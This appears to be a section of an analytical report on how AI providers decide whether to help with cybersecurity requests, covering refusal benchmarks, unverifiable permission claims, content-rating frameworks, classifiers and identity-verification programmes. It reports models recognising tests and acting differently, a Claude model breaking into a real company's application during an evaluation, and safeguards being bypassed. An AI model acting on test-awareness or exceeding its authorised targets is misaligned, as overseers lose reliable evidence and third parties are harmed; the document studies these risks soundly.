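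A near-perfect refusal score may mean that the model has become very reliable, or that it recognises a familiar kind of request and would fail on a new one. Harder test sets help to distinguish between these explanations. Anthropic reported results for Claude Opus 4.6 on higher-difficulty sets of both harmful and benign requests. The benign requests are needed because a model could pass a harder harmful set by refusing more of everything.

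A comparison between models can also be unfair when the attacks were developed against only some of them. Red-teamers found the attacks for the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark by competing against particular models, including Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but not Sonnet 5. Anthropic therefore warned that Sonnet 5's lower attack rate wasn't directly comparable with Sonnet 4.6's. Red teams have the same problem when they test an old model, fix its failures and then reuse the same attacks on its successor.

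### Models that suspect a test

A refusal rate also predicts real behaviour only if recognising a test doesn't change how the agent acts. Sonnet 5's output mentioned a possible test significantly more often than that of earlier models, and Anthropic found that the model's internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. The company had seen only modest effects on the model's behaviour. But one limitation that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists for its assessment of dangerous model behaviour is that awareness of testing may be more common than the company believes.

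Such awareness could bias the results in either direction. A model that suspects a safety test may refuse a malicious request that it would accept from a real user, making the published refusal rate too high. A model that thinks the targets are simulated may go ahead because it expects no harm, making the rate too low. The Claude model that broke into a real company's application during an evaluation made this second mistake, believing it was part of an exercise. Evaluators who call a task a competition deliberately encourage that belief, so their results are better evidence of what a model can do than of what it would refuse.

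More realistic tests give a model fewer clues that it is being tested, but it may still recognise them. Testers can't easily compare the results with real use, because nobody knows for certain which real requests are malicious. Counting only the runs in which a model mentions a test may miss runs in which it recognises one without writing it down. Testers can give the model the same task with and without obvious signs of a test and compare the refusal rates. Matching rates offer some reassurance, unless the model recognised both versions as tests.

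## Deciding without relying on the user's word

Users can falsely claim to have permission, and in the attackers' logs, models often accept such claims. When nobody can check a claim, a developer can base the decision instead on what the work involves, what the agent learns about the target, the user's verified identity, or the account's past activity.

### The argument about unverifiable claims

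1. A false claim of permission costs almost nothing to make.
2. The model can't check whether the claim is true.
3. Dishonest users will therefore make the claim whenever it gets them help.
4. A statement that dishonest users make as readily as honest ones doesn't separate the two groups.
5. So the claim shouldn't decide whether the model helps.

Lying carries some risk for the user. It leaves a record, and the user's later requests may contradict the lie, as when the hacker in the Mexican case claimed to be working on a bug bounty and then wanted logs deleted. But someone with a throwaway account has little to lose from either.

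Jones and colleagues write of "the impossibility of reliable authorization verification", which is a fair description for a model in the middle of a conversation. A company that can take a few days can verify authorization more reliably, for example by looking up a business registration or asking for a client reference.

Dishonest users are more likely to claim permission when the claim gets them something. If models ignored such claims, attackers would have no reason to make them, and the remaining claims might be fairly honest. Once a developer makes a model more willing to help users who claim permission, attackers learn to make the claim, and it loses its value as evidence.

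A model can still use some of what users say. A user's list of the systems a test may touch gives the agent useful limits, even if the user had no right to order the test. An admission of bad intent also deserves more weight than a claim of good intent, because few people gain by falsely admitting to a crime. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which gives security professionals more latitude, prohibits any request with stated malicious intent, however thoroughly the company has vetted the user.

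### What a claim and a credential are worth

Suppose that 10,000 people ask an agent to test a website for weaknesses, and 1% of them are malicious. Of the malicious users, 60% claim to have permission, compared with 40% of the honest ones. Suppose that 40% of the honest users hold a credential that the provider has verified, but only 1% of the malicious users do.

| What the provider knows | Malicious users | Honest users | Probability that the user is malicious |
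|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| The user claims permission | 60 | 3,960 | 1.5% |
| The user holds a credential | 1 | 3,960 | 0.03% |
| The user holds no credential | 99 | 5,940 | 1.6% |

The claim has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour of malice, so it slightly increases suspicion. The credential has a ratio of 1/40, so it nearly removes suspicion. As many honest users make the claim as hold the credential, so the difference comes entirely from how many malicious users can produce each.

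Whether to help also depends on the stakes. If *p* is the probability that the user is malicious, *H* the harm from helping a malicious user and *B* the benefit from helping an honest one, then helping does more good than harm on average when

*H*/*B* < (1 − *p*)/*p*

With no information about the user, the provider should help as long as the harm is less than 99 times the benefit. A claim of permission lowers this limit to 66, and a credential raises it to 3,960. Nobody can measure harm and benefit this precisely, but the calculation shows why one rule won't suit every task. The provider can help everyone fix insecure code, because doing so is very unlikely to cause serious harm. Attacking a live system might do so much damage that only a credential could justify helping. For some tasks even a credential isn't enough, and Anthropic's programme prohibits extortion and the mass destruction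 of data for every user.

### The cost to honest professionals

One objection is that most people who claim permission are telling the truth. In the example, a provider that refused everyone who made the claim would turn away 66 honest users for each malicious one. Many of the honest users would be professionals hired to do this work. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) concedes that restrictions meant to prevent harm have "historically created friction for good-faith work".

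An agent can give a user's claim of authority no weight and still help. If a task is safe enough to do for a stranger, a professional can get help with it without claiming anything. Accepting claims might not serve professionals reliably anyway, since a true statement of authority sometimes seems to make models more cautious.

Comparing the number of people on each side may also be misleading. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* that a small fraction of attacks causes a disproportionate share of the total harm. Inconveniencing 66 testers could be worthwhile to stop the one attacker from shutting down a hospital, but not to stop that person from defacing a hobby site.

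These replies still don't serve a professional who needs help with dangerous work they have a right to do. That person needs a way to prove that right outside the conversation.

### Judging the technical content

Linder and colleagues, most of them at Irregular, want refusals to depend on what a request would accomplish. Security experts rated sample requests while ignoring the stated intent. They then looked for pairs that seemed alike but deserved different answers, and revised the rating scheme until it separated them. The final scheme has five parameters. The table applies them to the request to search a company's cloud storage for files likely to contain passwords, copy them and clear the activity logs. Three leading models had accepted or refused this request depending on how it was introduced.

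| Parameter | What it measures | Rating of the example |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | Meaningful, because it performs core steps of stealing passwords |
| Offensive risk | The expected harm if the user is malicious | Moderate, because the passwords could open other systems |
| Technical complexity | The expertise the work demonstrates | Low to moderate, because it uses standard cloud operations |
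| Defensive benefit | How much the work could improve security | Limited, though a rare audit might call for something similar |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest users would ask for this | Low, because defenders seldom clear logs |

Someone has to set a policy that turns the ratings into a decision. The strictest example in the paper allows only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. It would refuse this request because of the risk alone, whatever the user said about an audit. Irregular warns that this policy would also block many useful defensive requests, so the company offers more complex policies that use all five ratings.

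The scheme can draw finer distinctions than a ban on topics, even among requests about the same code. Checking private code for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack, and checking it for common security flaws contributes a little. Writing a program that exploits those flaws contributes meaningfully, and finding other people's systems to run it on completes most of an attack. The experts also rated a request to make software start automatically on Windows as less risky, and more common among honest users, than the same request for a type of network device, although MITRE ATT&CK puts both under the same technique.

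A request's content can also reveal a harmful purpose that the user doesn't state. One sample request about a hospital's backup power contains two routine maintenance instructions and a third that would delay emergency power unless the user's own staff account was still active. The experts gave the request the highest risk rating, and no job title would make it acceptable.

The main weakness is that people have to assign the ratings. The experts disagreed over whether one task required one to three years' experience or three to ten, and Linder and colleagues call the frequency ratings "highly subjective". They suggest using several raters and eventually training a classifier on the raters' judgements.

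The complexity rating may suit chatbots better than agents. Its rationale is that a model adds little to what the user could already do if the task is easy, but an agent can do an easy task thousands of times unattended. Linder and colleagues propose distinguishing between advice and execution in a later version, which would help.

### Blocking a request or passing it to a weaker model

Providers already run classifiers that judge content automatically. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity work into four groups for this purpose:

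- **Prohibited use**, such as ransomware, which offers attackers far more than defenders.
- **High-risk dual use**, such as penetration testing, where the right answer depends on who is working and with what authorisation.
- **Low-risk dual use**, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, which tends to favour defence.
- **Benign use**, such as fixing known flaws or responding to a break-in.

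Fable 5's classifiers are designed to block all prohibited and high-risk requests, and they also block a large share of low-risk ones as a safety margin. Anthropic says it will keep blocking penetration testing on Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows are legitimate. The company has thus accepted that the content of a penetration testing request isn't enough to show whether the requester is legitimate.

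When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Anthropic reported that the model's safeguards, which normally pass flagged requests to Opus 4.8, triggered in less than 5% of sessions. That figure covers biology, chemistry and distillation as well as cybersecurity. It is also an average over all users, and a penetration tester would see far more interruptions than a novelist.

The corresponding figure for Opus 5 comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, which predicts that the model's cybersecurity classifiers will intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. If Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers stepped in 20 times in a given amount of work, Opus 5's would do so about three times. Anthropic based this on testing before release, and it doesn't give a rate for either model's cybersecurity classifiers alone. Multiplying the 5% by 0.15 would therefore not give Opus 5's rate. (The similar fall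 in biology-related switches after the August update to Fable 5 is a separate result.)

Opus 5's classifiers work in two stages, like those OpenAI uses for Astra, and the first stage reads the model's activations. The most notable rule change allows Opus 5 to look for weaknesses in source code, the form in which programmers write software. It still may not look for them in compiled programs, the form in which users receive software. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't. Having the code is therefore modest evidence that the user is a defender, and it is harder to fake than a stated purpose. The evidence is weaker when the software is open source, because anyone can download the code.

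Passing a request to a weaker model makes mistakes less harmful, because an honest user still gets an answer while an attacker loses the strongest model's help. In one test, models tried to turn known flaws in an outdated version of Firefox into working attacks, with some of its defences removed. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, so switching from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 would cut the success rate on this task by about nine-tenths. Anthropic ran both models without safeguards, and in normal use Opus 4.8 might also refuse.

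Classifiers have held up fairly well in outside tests. One company spent about 100 hours attacking Opus 5's safeguards and completed one task, using a method that Anthropic doesn't expect to work widely. Another company spent 16 hours and completed none.

Deciding without relying on the user's word can cause false alarms. After Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the new classifier flags benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The company judged that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work. Honest programmers therefore get more false alarms because of a technique that may not have been very dangerous.

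### Checking the surroundings before acting

An agent can also inspect the target before deciding, as Jones and colleagues recommend in their Cybersecurity Refusal Framework. The evidence there usually takes more effort to fake than a written claim, and is particularly useful for disproving one. If a user says a server is a private machine for practice but it holds a clinic's appointment system, the agent can tell that the claim is false without knowing anything about the user. The bulk-mail model had this kind of evidence in the names on the mailing lists, but explained it away.

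An agent's surroundings are much less useful for confirming a claim than for disproving it. A genuine company website looks the same whether or not the company has hired a tester. Checking also helps only if the agent acts on the result. In the framework's experiments, agents often recognised that a site was live and carried on anyway.

A developer could make the check more formal. Anthropic already asks customers who apply through a cloud provider to run a command that proves they administer the account. A similar step could require users to prove that they control a website before an agent tests it. This would stop people from pointing the agent at a stranger's site, but it wouldn't prove that the user is authorized to test the site. A junior employee, for example, may be able to change a company's website without having the authority to order an attack on it. The check would also exclude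 many outside testers who have permission to test a site they don't control.

### Verifying who the user is

In identity programmes, the provider checks a user's claims outside the conversation. The user provides proof once, and the provider then relaxes some safeguards for that account.

OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 because a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" could come from a defender or an intruder. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the three levels the programme had by May. In one published example, a user asked for a working demonstration of a known flaw. Ordinary GPT-5.5 blocked the request or offered safer alternatives, while the version for verified defenders wrote it. That version declined to run the demonstration against a live site, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for specialised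 work, built the tool to do so.

The example also shows that knowing who a user is doesn't establish whether they have permission to target a particular site. The request named a placeholder site and included no proof that its owner had agreed. OpenAI requires approved users to stay within authorised work and monitors them for misuse, but the model still relied on the user to choose a site whose owner had agreed.

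In August OpenAI replaced these levels with Daybreak Blue, for most defenders, and Daybreak Red, for advanced research and testing. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each set-up completed requests for advanced work such as developing attacks and bypassing logins.

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with standard safeguards | 1.5% |
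| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue removes the classifiers that screen cybersecurity requests, but this made almost no difference here because the model itself still refused. Verifying a user helps only if every layer that can refuse uses the result. OpenAI had to train a separate model to do this for advanced work.

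Anthropic's programme has three tiers, which since October 2026 have covered its recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to incidents, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests and developing attack tools | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, though reviews currently take longer |
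| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None |

Individuals show a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. For Red Team Access, a company's own testing team must show evidence of its security programme and its members' skills. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and usually won't accept a screenshot.

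The confirmation about future tests still rests on the applicant's word, but the applicant is an identified organisation that could lose its access and reputation by lying. By default, Anthropic also limits the credential to work on the organisation's own systems and independent bug-bounty research. A firm that wants to test its clients' systems needs separate approval for that service.

A provider has to set up identity checks before it needs them. On 12 June 2026 the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, requiring Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic couldn't reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after the government lifted the controls.

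### Watching an account over time

Monitoring can catch patterns that aren't visible in any single decision, such as task splitting, repeated attempts or a story that changes from day to day. As the earlier calculation showed, ten weak signs together can justify a closer look. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

Identity checks make this kind of monitoring more effective. Someone who has shown a passport can't easily return under a new name after a ban, and the provider can more confidently link that person's requests to one another. Applicants also describe their planned work, which reviewers can compare with the account's activity. Without that description, a penetration tester's history may look much like an intruder's.

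The drawback of monitoring is that it takes time. Anthropic needed ten days to map the GTG-1002 campaign after detecting it, and the Mexican campaign had lasted about a month before the company banned the accounts. Monitoring suits harm that builds up slowly but does little to stop an attack that takes an afternoon. It also can't connect accounts that have no usable link between them.

People also have to review what the software flags. According to an October version of the page for Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, most customers of Amazon's Bedrock service couldn't join because Bedrock didn't yet support human review of automated safety flags.

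### Stolen credentials, privacy and exclusion

The credential in the worked example was strong evidence because only 1% of malicious users had one. If forgery or theft raised that to 10%, the probability that a holder was malicious would rise from 0.03% to 0.25%, still well below the 1% for users in general. If attackers obtained credentials as often as honest users, holding one would no longer be evidence of honesty. A false credential would also do more damage than a false claim, because the agent allows more to users who have a credential.

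Both companies therefore try to keep a credential with the person who earned it. OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to register at least one physical security key whose secret can't be copied to another device, though they may also have a second approved way of signing in. Anthropic requires Defense Access users to replace their software's keys at least every seven days, and will stop accepting such keys in that tier from 15 December 2026. These measures make theft harder, but they don't stop an approved employee from misusing the access.

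Verification can go wrong without any attacker. OpenAI removed Daybreak Blue access from some individual users after finding a technical fault in its own verification process. Those users had to apply again, with no guarantee of approval.

Identity checks and monitoring reduce users' privacy even when they work as intended. Users hand over identity documents, and the provider stores conversations that may describe unfixed weaknesses in the users' systems. Anthropic says it logs all human access to data from its Mythos-class models, deletes the data after 30 days in almost all cases and doesn't train models on it. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warns that safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" are now closely linked. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control, which would partly address the concern.

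Small defenders have the hardest time qualifying. Individuals can't get Anthropic's Red Team Access. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with security certificates and evidence of recent work. Without accreditation or similar proof, a skilled tester who opened a one-person firm last month would fail the first two requirements. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and OpenAI doesn't approve anyone under 18.

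In the worked example, 60% of honest users have no credential, and lacking one raises the probability that a user is malicious only from 1% to 1.6%. A provider therefore has little reason to treat these users with more suspicion. It can require a credential only for the most dangerous work and leave everything else open. Anthropic does something like this by letting everyone review code and patch known flaws.

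Small organisations can also benefit from the tools without qualifying for them. Anthropic's rules allow an approved security firm to use Claude on a client's systems and give the client only the finished report. OpenAI lets approved partners build its cybersecurity models into products and services. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software. These arrangements help a clinic that can hire a firm more than they help an independent researcher, whose own work stays restricted.

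### Attackers who leave for other models

These safeguards apply only to people who use the provider's models. The Spanish-speaking hacker in the Cisco Talos logs gave up arguing with a model that refused and got the work done on one without safeguards. No identity check or classifier on the first model would have prevented this, and its honest users would still have had to put up with both.

How much a refusal achieves therefore depends on what the attacker can get elsewhere. When Anthropic tested other models on the flaws that the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to find, several less capable ones found them too, including Kimi K2.7, from a rival developer. Blocking Fable 5 from finding those flaws would have protected almost nobody. The Firefox results suggest that refusing to turn flaws into working attacks achieves more, because the gap between models was much wider on that task.

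Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks measures what an attacker gains over existing tools. In one of its hypothetical cases, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious then, but the same output gets the lowest rating today because every scanner detects the flaw. Similarly, a refusal can lose its value as freely available models improve.

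Having to switch still hinders an attacker. The hacker in the logs lost time, and someone who needs the strongest model's abilities may find no substitute. But the provider can no longer monitor an attacker who leaves, and any record it had built up becomes useless. The provider therefore has a reason to refuse narrowly, mainly when people can't get the help elsewhere. Anthropic applies that test to vulnerability finding on Fable 5, aiming to block searches for flaws that other widely available models would miss.
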